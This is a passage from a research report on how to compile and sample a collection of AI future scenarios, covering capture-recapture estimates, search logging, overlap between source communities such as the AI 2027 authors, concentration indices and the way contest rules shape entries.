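Some texts won't turn up in any search. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting wild animals, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many were missed. Suppose one search finds 60 scenarios, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. The two searches found 80 different scenarios, so they missed about 40.

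1. The second route found 20 of the first route's 60 scenarios, or one third.
2. If the two routes are independent, the second route probably found about one third of all the scenarios there are.
3. Its 40 scenarios are therefore one third of the total, which makes the total 120. As a formula, this is 60 × 40 / 20.
4. Together the routes found 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different scenarios, so about 40 remain unseen.

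Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a slightly different formula for small samples. With M texts from one route, n from the other and m in both, the estimated total is (M + 1)(n + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. In the example, that gives 118, and their variance formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 90 to 146. The number of unseen scenarios could therefore be from about 10 to 66, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

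The method worked well in a test by Spoor and colleagues. They looked for reports of randomised trials published in one medical journal over almost 11 years, once through the Medline database and once by reading the issues. They estimated that there were 160 reports in total, two of which neither search had found. The Medline search missed reports because of poor indexing and the readers missed them through human error, so there was little reason for both to miss the same ones.

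Conditions are rarely this favourable for AI scenarios. Suppose the true total is 200 scenarios, and 80 of them come from one community whose members post on the same forum and cite one another. A researcher searches the forum's tags, then follows references from a well-known report by a member of that community. Both methods are much more likely to find the community's scenarios than anyone else's.

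| | Scenarios that exist | Found by tag | Found by references | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the community | 80 | 48 | 32 | 19 |
| Outside the community | 120 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is again 120 scenarios in total, 40 of them unseen. But 120 are actually unseen, 101 of them from outside the community. The overlap is large mainly because both search routes lead to the same people, yet it makes the search look nearly complete.

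Estimating the two groups separately helps somewhat. The simple formula gives about 81 scenarios inside the community, which is almost right, and 96 outside it. But the outside figure depends on a single shared text, and the small-sample formula gives only 58. The researcher also has to know where the community ends before she can divide the texts this way.

Search routes that rarely find the same texts cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If a scholarly database and a forum tag turned up 60 and 40 scenarios, with only two in common, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 2 = 1,200. That number means very little, because most forum posts had no chance of appearing in the database. Capture-recapture makes sense only if each route could have found any text in the target population.

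Failing to recognise duplicates also makes the estimate too high. If five of the 20 shared scenarios go unnoticed because the two routes led to different versions or titles, the estimated total rises from 120 to 160. The researcher therefore needs to decide what counts as the same work before she compares the lists.

With a third route, she can test whether some pairs of routes overlap more than chance would explain, and adjust for it. Bennett, Latham and colleagues used databases, experts and hand searching in a review of strength training for older people, and capture-recapture indicated that they had missed three studies. Another technique, based on how lopsided the results were, gave an estimate of 16. Estimates also depend on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers used two models to estimate the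 number of missing articles. The models gave 82 and 127 for the first review, and 140 and 188 for the second.

It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum when the search routes share a community. The researcher should choose routes that depend on different people, such as an open call through trade unions and a search of government websites. She has to run each route in full and record everything it finds, including texts she already has. *The AI Risk Repository* lists each document under a single route, so its published counts don't show the overlap needed for an estimate. Even a good estimate gives only the number of unseen texts, and whether any of them describe a new kind of future is a separate statistical problem.

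### Records that let others check the collection

Medical researchers have a standard for reporting searches, PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. The current version, which Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, set out as a 27-item checklist, is mainly for studies of health treatments, but much of it suits a collection of scenarios. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA-S*, added 16 items on the search itself, including how to report browsing, following references and contacting experts. The researcher in the invented example could keep a log like this for each source:

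| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | Publications page of one think tank, browsed 3 November 2026 |
| Exact search | "AI" AND (scenario OR futures), titles only, 2023 to 2026 |
| Counts at each stage | 140 found, 12 duplicates, 31 read in full, 9 kept |
| Screening | Two people worked separately and disagreed about four texts |
| Near misses | Forecast of benchmark scores, excluded because it describes no events |
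| Other routes to the same texts | Forum tag found three of the nine, an expert named two |
| Saved copies | File and public web archive, same day |

The compiler should report each search exactly as she ran it, because nobody can repeat a search from a description such as "we searched for AI futures". The 2009 version of PRISMA required the full search for only one database. The 2020 version requires it for every database, register and website, which matters for a collection that comes largely from websites. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which, even among reviews with a librarian as co-author, still only 64 per cent had reproducible searches.

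Reasons for exclusion are as useful as the counts. Barnett and colleagues reported how many records they dropped for being too short, so a reader who wants early or informal scenarios knows that there is more to find in the same library. That reader could not have known this if the team had marked all 436 rejected abstracts "not relevant". PRISMA also calls for authors to cite the texts that nearly qualified. For a gap map, these are the texts most likely to fill an empty cell under a slightly looser rule.

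The log should also record changes to the rule. Slattery and colleagues registered their plan before searching and disclosed that they later added two grounds for exclusion. If a researcher adds a rule after seeing the texts, readers need to be able to check whether it removed every text from a cell.

A review can follow the PRISMA reporting checklist and still search narrowly. Barnett and colleagues followed it but searched only one society's library, in English. Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge the quality of a review.

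Saved copies help settle disputes over coding. If a second coder disagrees with an entry two years later and has only the live page, she can't tell whether the first coder misread the text or the author has since rewritten it.

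## Reports and forum posts: who writes them and how they depend on one another

A search log shows how the researcher found each text, but not where its ideas came from. She can often trace the ideas in a report, because authors tend to thank their reviewers, name their funders and cite the scenarios they borrowed from. Forum posts usually contain less of this information, though a post responding to somebody else's scenario will normally link to it.

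### Who writes dated scenarios

AI companies seem to publish few detailed scenarios, although at least one has paid for scenario work. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years, and promised a sequel. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him a year later, the job limited what he could say in public about the future, and the sequel did not appear. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. A researcher building a collection in 2023 would have found no sequel and might have concluded that nobody had one in mind.

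Company leaders publish essays about the future, such as *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Kapoor and colleagues link to it as an example when they write that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove whatever slows change in society. A collection therefore gets the companies' views mostly from such essays and from former employees.

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with three colleagues: Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in chip production. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a livelier style, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, helped build the website. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor it does not name. The project has since shifted its aim from forecasting to making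 recommendations, and in its *AI 2040* the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The Centre for Future Generations writes mainly for European policymakers. Convergence Analysis is a research group that wants to reduce existential risk from AI. In 2024 it announced on LessWrong the project most similar to the one this report describes. It would collect publicly proposed AI scenarios, find the variables on which they differ, and generate new scenarios from the combinations. Its sampling frame was the AI safety literature, and it gave priority to dangerous scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years. A researcher who started from such a collection would be starting with a sample shaped by both choices.

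The Foresight Institute produced *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios, because it thought discussion concentrated on a few futures with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. In one scenario, developers build powerful tools with little ability to act on their own. In the other, decentralised groups speed up defensive technologies, an idea known as d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts from organisations such as Ethereum, Google and the Future of Life Institute.

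Government foresight units, such as those in the UK and Canada, write for their own departments. If the UK unit consulted any of the people named here, that overlap would be worth recording.

### How the texts are connected

The links between the Centre for Future Generations and the AI Futures Project are well documented. The Centre for Future Generations names four earlier projects that inspired its scenarios. Three come from RAND, Shell and the IPCC. The fourth, and the only one entirely about AI, is Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which gave the team early ideas about which factors to track. Kokotajlo and Lifland later commented on the team's drafts, as did Justin Bullock and Zershaaneh Qureshi, who have both worked for Convergence Analysis. The acknowledgements of *AI 2027* in turn include Qureshi and Daan Juijn, one of the four people who wrote the Centre for Future Generations scenarios.

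The two projects also use similar numbers. The Centre for Future Generations assumed that the computing power used for the largest training run would at first grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, depending on the scenario, and noted that this was consistent with the 3.4 in *AI 2027*. If 3.4 is badly wrong, both sets of scenarios could be wrong in the same direction.

Even careful acknowledgements can be incomplete. The Centre for Future Generations says it consulted 20 experts but names 18. It also thanks Concordia AI for contributing several experts but lists nobody with that affiliation. There may therefore be more links than a researcher can document.

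Money is another connection, though a limited one. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, including one for the Centre for Future Generations' scenario work. In a blog post that also describes his unpaid role with the AI Futures Project, Alexander wrote that the reception of *AI 2027* in the United States had encouraged the funders to support similar scenarios in Europe. The $30,000 grant cannot have shaped the Centre's original scenarios, because the team had finalised their content in April 2025. According to the final report on the Centre's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the grant paid for staff time in early 2026, when the team was revising the scenarios and building a dashboard. A researcher should therefore date each link before deciding what it could have influenced.

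Other texts exist because of *AI 2027*. The project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and named three earlier pieces that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas early on, wrote an alternative branch. Within weeks of publication, the AI Futures Project reported that a writer called Yitzi had used its scenario as the starting point for *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade.

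Replies like Yitzi's disagree with the original but still depend on it. Yitzi changes the ending but keeps much of the set-up, such as the starting date and the intelligence explosion that the shocks delay. The Foresight Institute reacted to the same kind of scenario by choosing different premises, so its work adds more variety to the collection.

Being thanked in a text is weak evidence of having influenced it. The *AI 2027* team says that hundreds of people reviewed its text, and those it names include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of predictions that AGI is near. It also names the economist Anton Korinek, who is listed among the people who helped with Foresight's tool scenario. Treating every shared reviewer as a link would soon put nearly everybody in one community. A workable approach is to merge texts that share an author or a storyline, record shared reviewers, funders and figures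 without merging, and write this rule down before seeing how it affects the results.

### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared market shares, and it works equally well for a collection of texts. Suppose that five source communities supply 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the scenarios:

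0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.2025 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.30

The index of 0.30 is the chance that two scenarios come from the same community if the researcher draws one at random, returns it and draws again. Five equal communities would give an index of 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of communities, which here is about 3.3, so the five communities are as concentrated as 3.3 equal ones would be.

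The calculation treats the communities as separate. If two communities with shares *a* and *b* turn out to be linked, the researcher adds the two shares before squaring. This raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

| Communities merged | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 3.3 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.310 | 3.2 |
| 45% and 15% | 0.435 | 2.3 |
| 45% and 25% | 0.525 | 1.9 |

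Whether the two smallest groups belong together hardly affects the index, so the researcher can concentrate on the largest ones. If two groups are only partly linked, she can add part of 2*ab* to the index. Counting the link between the two largest communities as half a merger gives an index of 0.4125 and an effective number of 2.4. The choice of half is a judgement, so it is safer to also publish the figures for no merger and full merger.

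Ten real texts show how much the choice can matter. Four come from Kokotajlo or the AI Futures Project: *What 2026 Looks Like*, *AI 2027*, the piece about a company CEO taking over the world, and *AI 2040*. Two are the alternatives by Abecassis and Yitzi. The remaining four are the sets from the Centre for Future Generations, the Foresight Institute and the British and Canadian governments. The table counts each set as one document.

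| How the ten texts are grouped | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By author or organisation | 40% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| With the two alternatives added to the largest group | 60% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| With the Centre for Future Generations added as well | 70% | 0.52 | 1.9 |

These ten documents are an illustration rather than a sample, and a researcher who knew more government reports would get higher numbers. But by tracing the acknowledgements, she can find that ten documents from seven authors or organisations represent the equivalent of only two communities.

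The last merger is the hardest to justify. Under the rule above, the two teams would stay separate, because they share reviewers and figures but no author or storyline. Their contents also differ, since the Centre for Future Generations has a scenario in which AI progress stalls and *AI 2027* does not. The index measures where texts come from and treats everything within a community as the same. A low effective number is therefore a reason to distrust percentages from the collection, such as "70 per cent of scenarios feature a US-China race". It cannot show whether a given cell is empty because of the dominant group. To find that out, the researcher has to remove the group and recount.

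### What each community assumes

Comparing sets on the same few variables shows which futures depend on a single community.

| Set | Speed of AI progress | Who leads | Role of the state | Is a plateau possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI automates coding in early 2027, with an intelligence explosion that year | One US company, with China behind | Protects and later oversees the leading company | No |
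| Centre for Future Generations | From stalled progress to superintelligence | A few firms, rival states or many developers | From late regulation to an arms race or a treaty | Yes, in one scenario of five |
| Foresight Institute | Strong tools but no AGI | Many groups, in the d/acc scenario | Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure, in the tool scenario | Developers limit AI by choice |
| UK government, 2026 | From a slowdown to top capability | From two US companies to many developers | No new action by the UK government | Yes, a slowdown |

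The dates for *AI 2027* come from *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. If the researcher gathered only the AI Futures Project's work, she would find no scenario in which AI progress stalls for technical reasons, only ones in which governments decide to slow it, as in *AI 2040*. She might also report that no one had imagined a close race between several companies. Max Harms objected that *AI 2027* was too quick to assume a single US leader. Its authors replied that most industries have one, and that during an intelligence explosion even a few months' lead would become a wide gap in capability. In their scenario, fast progress leads to concentrated control, so their texts are unlikely to fill the cell for fast progress with dispersed control.

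A collection of Foresight's work alone would have different gaps, since it would leave out every future with an arms race towards AGI. Foresight's work also raises a coding problem. In the tool scenario, AI stays limited because people choose to limit it, whereas in the plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, the methods stop working. A single "slow progress" code would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to act.

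The people a team consults can also hold different views from the wider community. According to Foresight's announcement, nearly every expert interviewed preferred the tool future, at least for the near term. A commenter on the announcement had surveyed Effective Altruism Forum users, and only one of 39 had voted for banning AI agents. The comparison is rough because the survey implied a permanent ban, whereas the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, according to one of the scenario's authors.

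The Centre for Future Generations has the broadest coverage in the table despite its close ties to the AI Futures Project, probably because of its method. Listing combinations of factors forces a team to consider futures it would not have written spontaneously, and outside reviewers can add more. But a grid can vary only the factors its makers include. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, including automated AI research, alignment and an arms race. It dropped fast uptake of AI because it thought uptake depended heavily on other things, such as what AI systems can do and how developers compete. It dropped job losses for a similar reason. The grid therefore cannot produce two scenarios that differ only in how quickly people adopt the same technology.

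That omission matters because the Centre for Future Generations has since tested more than forty policy options against its five scenarios and published the twenty that did well in all of them. A policy could pass that test and still fail if AI becomes very capable but hospitals, courts and small firms take decades to adopt it.

### Why some views produce few scenarios

Some specialists expect such a world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A single "speed of progress" variable cannot record this view properly. The collection needs one code for how fast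 AI systems improve and another for how fast society changes.

The larger difficulty is that this view has produced few dated stories. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and considers the lack of concrete scenarios a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the team's worldview. They think the social effects of a technology emerge from how people use it and are hard to foresee, and that political choices could still lead to very different futures.

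Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani made a related argument in another essay in November 2026. One quadrant of their two-by-two chart holds people who expect superintelligence to overwhelm every obstacle. It also includes some of the industry's fiercest critics, because they see slowing AI development as the main protection. The opposite quadrant holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani place themselves with those who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously, and describe a "sparsity of thinking" in that quadrant.

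Their medical example shows what a scenario from this quadrant might contain. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The authors want to know whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of the tests in computer simulations. Someone could turn this into a story with dates, in which a regulator changes its rules in 2029 and a drug reaches patients in 2032. The essay itself would fail the inclusion rule because it describes a research programme, not a course of events.

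The essay is not a survey of the literature, and its authors were launching an organisation to work in the quadrant they called sparse, so their claim that few people write about it needs checking. The claim also seems to conflict with the 2025 guide, in which Narayanan and Kapoor describe their framework as "widely shared, albeit implicitly", including by people who manage AI strategy in industry. Both claims can be true if many people hold the view but few write it down, in which case a compiler who relies on published texts would underestimate how common it is.

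Suppose that half of 1,000 specialists expect fast change and half expect slow change. If 10 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second write a dated scenario, the collection will contain 50 scenarios of fast change and 5 of slow change. Slow change will then appear in about 9 per cent of the texts, although 50 per cent of the specialists expect it. More searching cannot correct this, because the missing scenarios were never written. Prizes may not help much either. The AI Futures Project's $2,500 offer was open to people who disagreed with it, but only if they answered with a scenario.

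The second part of *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with far more advanced AI and calls this a scenario. It has no dates, but it belongs in the collection because it depicts a future state of the world. The researcher can also keep a separate list of positions that people have argued in essays, and mark which of them have no scenario. She can then tell whether an empty cell represents a future nobody has considered or a well-known position whose supporters have not written a scenario.

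Some futures are missing because of how writers choose events, whoever the writers are. *AI 2027* was meant to show the most likely course of events, so it left out shocks that were each less likely than not. In their reply to Yitzi, its authors gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A story that includes only events more likely than not would contain none of them, and ten teams following the same rule would all leave them out. The authors also considered a wider range of futures possible than their story shows. In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project said it might write new endings and was especially keen on one with longer timelines.

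### Whether the largest community has earned its share

One could defend the uneven balance by arguing that one community supplies most of the scenarios because it has thought about the question longest, so treating its dominance as bias would penalise expertise. Some evidence supports this argument. Kokotajlo was writing year-by-year AI scenarios before ChatGPT existed. Narayanan and Kapoor call his 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", though they disagree with him about almost everything that follows. Lifland has ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative.

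But the track record is much weaker on other variables. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2021 story's predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast. On that evidence, the community's scenarios deserve more trust about how fast AI systems improve than about how voters, employers or courts respond. A researcher who wanted to give expert scenarios more weight would have to set the weights separately for each variable.

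Texts based on long study can also depend on one another. *AI 2040* has six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Four of them wrote *AI 2027* and a fifth, Ryan Greenblatt, reviewed it. If the group is right about an intelligence explosion, it is right for largely the same reasons in both texts, so *AI 2040* adds little evidence on that point. It does add a future that *AI 2027* lacked, in which two governments agree to wait.

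The group's opponents have also considered the question, and the two sides debate it mostly in essays. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with the claim that society will adopt advanced AI slowly. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides jointly describe what they expect. The AI 2027 side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. A collection of scenarios would contain several texts from the first side and perhaps one undated text from the second.

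Events will settle some of these disagreements. Jan Kulveit has bet the AI Futures Project $800 against its $100 that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89 per cent sure. It comes due in April 2028.

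## Contest entries: how the rules fix the futures described

A contest can draw scenarios from people who would never have published one unprompted, so it is an obvious place to look for futures that institutes and forums leave out. But the organiser decides part of every entry in advance. In a 2022 contest, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, offered up to $100,000 for worldbuilding, which means inventing a detailed and consistent fictional world. It asked for plausible and desirable worlds that included artificial general intelligence.

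### What the 2022 rules settled in advance

Every entry had to follow the ground rules on the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page:

- It is 2045, and AGI is at least five years old.
- Technology is progressing fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- Three powers, the US, the EU and China, hold each other in an uneasy balance, and India, Africa and South America are catching up.
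- The world has avoided large wars and other global disasters.
- Life is not dystopian, and people have good reason for hope.

Entrants submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories, a piece of art or other media, and answers to 14 questions. The questions show which variables the institute left open.

| Variable | What the rules set | What entrants could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | By 2040 at the latest | The year, and how people keep AGI safe |
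| Speed of change | Rapid | Which sectors change, and how |
| Balance between states | Three main powers | Who makes decisions inside each |
| War and catastrophe | None | How the world avoided them |
| Overall outcome | Hopeful | What people find fulfilling |
| Spread of AI capability | Nothing | One leading system, a few or many |
| Inequality and human rights | Nothing | Better or worse than in 2022 |

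Because of the contest's rules, a lack of entries about AI stalling before AGI, or about a war between great powers, doesn't show what the entrants could imagine. In the invented example's table, the rules largely exclude scenarios from the two slow-progress cells. They allow scenarios in both fast-progress cells, and one of the contest's questions is close to "who controls the technology?" The contest is therefore a good source of scenarios that combine fast progress with dispersed control, but a poor source of slow-progress scenarios.

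In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explains that the organisers wanted AI to be the one big change and kept the rest of the world roughly as it was. They ruled out both a single world government and a world split into many tiny powers.

Several commenters on the Future of Life Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the future set by the rules made no sense, because a world with AGI would not stay recognisable for five years. An organiser replied that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, and that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave about a 20 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. One critic had little enthusiasm for stories set in a world that stayed recognisable, and others felt they could write an entry but not produce the required art.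 The rules may therefore have affected who entered as well as what they wrote.

Contest rules can also shift variables they never mention. A commenter called kokotajlod, evidently the Daniel Kokotajlo who later led *AI 2027*, predicted that entrants would "fiddle with the knobs" to reach a good future, for example by making AI easy to align. He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have described a virus that was not very infectious and masks that worked better than real ones, and policies based on those stories would have failed.

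Jackson Wagner, a finalist, later admitted to making the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless, which Wagner did not expect in reality. Wagner was also surprised by how dystopian many of the stories were. They were gloomy about large corporations and the climate, but mostly not about AI alignment. A coder who labelled every world "hopeful" because the rules required hopeful worlds would miss this gloom.

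The end date can also hide a bad outcome. Wagner pointed out that an entrant could describe a civilisation heading for destruction by AI in 2050 and still follow the rules, because life would keep improving until the timeline stopped in 2045.

### From 144 teams to 20 finalists

Wagner reported about 150 submissions in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The institute itself counted 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The worlds' serial numbers are a misleading guide to the size of the contest. One finalist is World 429, which is about three times the real total, perhaps because the website also numbered entries that people started but never submitted.

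The judges chose 20 finalists, and in 2022 anyone could read all of them online. The institute's contest page now directs readers to the winning entries, and a podcast series covers eight of those. The 124 entries that were not finalists, 86 per cent of the total, do not appear to be available as a set, although individual authors may have posted theirs elsewhere.

A researcher who codes only the finalists could easily miss a rare future. Suppose seven of the 144 entries described a future that appears nowhere else. If the judges had drawn the 20 finalists by lot, there would be about a 34 per cent chance that they picked none of the seven. But the judges wanted plausible and appealing worlds, which may have counted against unusual entries. If such entries had only half the normal chance of selection, the chance of missing all seven would be about 60 per cent.

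The plausibility test raised the same problem, but here the researcher did not apply the test and cannot remove it. She can ask the institute for the missing entries, or appeal to entrants through the contest's Discord channel. Even with only a list of answers to the question about the spread of AI capability, she could check whether the finalists were typical. If she gets nothing, she should describe her sampling frame as "finalists of the 2022 contest".

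### Familiar authors and bent rules

The institute ran the contest partly to find collaborators outside its existing network. It partly succeeded, since a Kenyan team reached the final with a world in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions. But a second prize went to a team from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge (CSER, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, 2022). Both centres also publish research on AI risk. If the collection already contains scenarios by members of this team, their contest entry comes from the same source community as those scenarios.

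The entry is also easy to count twice, because CSER calls it "Meraki" and an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* calls it "Core Central". The entry describes a supercomputer under Antarctica that directs a network of regional AI systems. According to the podcast, this central system eventually takes the world "beyond" nation states. That is hard to reconcile with a balance of power between the US, the EU and China, but the judges evidently accepted it.

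"Hall of Mirrors", a third-prize winner, meets the requirement that AGI has existed for five years, but its one AGI has almost no effect on the world. DeepMind keeps this system, called Siren, in quarantine, while less general AI systems transform daily life. AGI research has advanced slowly because computing is expensive and political disputes have cut its funding.

Michael Vassar, its main author, is a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, he said he expected AGI to come much more slowly than in his entry, and that even his version of events was "extremely contrived". He had also left out a rigged US election in 2032 that installs a comedian as president, because he thought a teammate found it too political. Coding the entry as Vassar's forecast would therefore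 misstate what he expects.

Entries that bend the contest rules are useful evidence for a gap map. The rules required a world without war but not a quarantined AGI, so the quarantined AGI shows more about what people imagine.

### The same sponsor, two years later

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, asked for work about risks rather than hopeful futures. Entrants had to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The most important criterion was how well an entry conveyed the risks, and the institute warned that entries weak on this were very unlikely to succeed. It accepted work only in English or with an English version. It received more than 180 submissions and published 13.

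Many of the 13 entries, including a video interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, explain an argument and so would fail the inclusion rule. Others probably qualify. *The Great Plan* follows officials who carry out a superintelligent AI's plan without understanding it, and *ZARA MARS* is a graphic novel set aboard a spaceship in 2052. In the video game *Ctrl+Cmd*, the player runs an AI company. One judge complained that nearly all technological progress in the game seemed to make society worse off, but that may be expected of a game written for a contest about danger.

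Suppose every work in both contests counted as a scenario and matched the mood the institute had asked for. Hopeful futures would make up 61 per cent of the published works (20 of 33) but only 44 per cent of the submissions (144 of about 324). The institute determined both figures by choosing the questions and how many works to publish. A researcher who compared the two contests might also conclude that people had become more pessimistic between 2022 and 2024, even though only the question had changed.

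### Contests of 2025 and 2026

The organisers of most later contests have asked for hopeful entries. The institute ran Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* in late 2025. In 2026 the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme held the AI Futures Challenge, announced in its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, and a separate prize for memes and other short media. The prize foundation XPRIZE launched a film competition in *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*.

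| Contest | What entrants had to produce | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | Work engaging with an essay against building AGI | Winners, with other entrants free to publish after losing |
| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | A future in which "AI has gone right" | All entries, in an online gallery |
| Existential Hope Meme Prize, 2026 | Short media about a realistic, hopeful future | All entries, on social media |
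| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | A short film or trailer about a hopeful future with technology | Some videos, on a YouTube playlist |

A fifth contest, The Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity’s future*, has a category for public AI and calls for stories that are "neither flawless nor catastrophic", which excludes the best and worst outcomes.

The Keep The Future Human contest constrained the position entries took more than their mood. Aguirre wrote the essay it was based on and helped judge the entries, so a story in which AGI turns out well had little chance of winning. Other compilers could copy the contest's rule that each entrant rate their use of AI from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (entirely AI-generated).

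The AI Futures Challenge solves the problem of unpublished entries, but its entries are less independent than those of 2022 because everyone first had to take the same 90-minute course, in which an AI avatar guides students through building their world. One world in the gallery, "Promptopia 2035", relies mainly on tool AI, like one of the Foresight Institute's own two scenarios. Two others replace corporate monopolies with more open or decentralised systems, like the second Foresight scenario. These two could fill the cell for dispersed control, but the organiser may have suggested the idea. The gallery also needs cleaning, since one item is labelled as a test.

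The film competition was by far the largest. Fortune (2026) describes it as an attempt by XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, to change a genre that leans towards dystopia. Google, an AI developer, backed it. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) reports more than 2,500 entries. In the winning film, a boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and something then emerges in the town's networks that quietly looks after everyone. After complaints about some videos, XPRIZE removed from its playlist those it considered inconsistent with its values. A researcher who saved copies only after the results were announced would have missed them.

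### How to record contest entries

The researcher's main options are to keep contest entries as a separate group, mark some of their values as "set by the rules", or count a whole contest as one source. The choice can change the results a great deal. Suppose she has 30 scenarios from reports, nine of them hopeful, and adds the 20 finalists from 2022, coding them all as hopeful. The hopeful share rises from 30% to 58% if she counts each finalist separately, but only to about 32% if she counts the contest as one source.

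| Treatment of the 20 finalists | Share of hopeful scenarios |
|---|---|
| Count each one | 58% (29 of 50) |
| Count the contest as one source | 32% (10 of 31) |
| Leave them out for this variable | 30% (9 of 30) |

The first figure is misleading, because the 20 finalists reflect a single decision by the institute. But counting the contest as one source for every variable would discard information. Each team chose whether to describe one dominant AI system or many, so the contest contains 20 choices on that variable, much like an anthology by 20 independent writers.

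The researcher should therefore decide how to count entries separately for each variable. Where the rules fix a value, she should mark it "set by the rules" and leave it out when reporting shares. Where the rules leave the choice open, she can count each team separately, after merging teams that belong to the same source community. If an entry bends a rule, as "Hall of Mirrors" does, she should code what the text describes and note the rule beside it. She also needs to save a copy of the rules so that later coders can tell which choices were the entrant's own.

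A contest entry can fill a cell on a gap map even if the organiser dictated every value in it, but the absence of an entry is informative only if the rules allowed one. If contests are kept as a separate group, the researcher can draw the map with and without them to show readers which cells contain only futures that an organiser prescribed.

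## Science fiction: what selection rules do to the picture

Contest organisers decide part of a scenario before anyone writes it. Novelists and screenwriters get no such brief, but there is too much science fiction to code it all, so researchers have to choose which works to include. Their selection rule can shape the results as much as a contest's rules do.

### Whether fiction belongs in the collection

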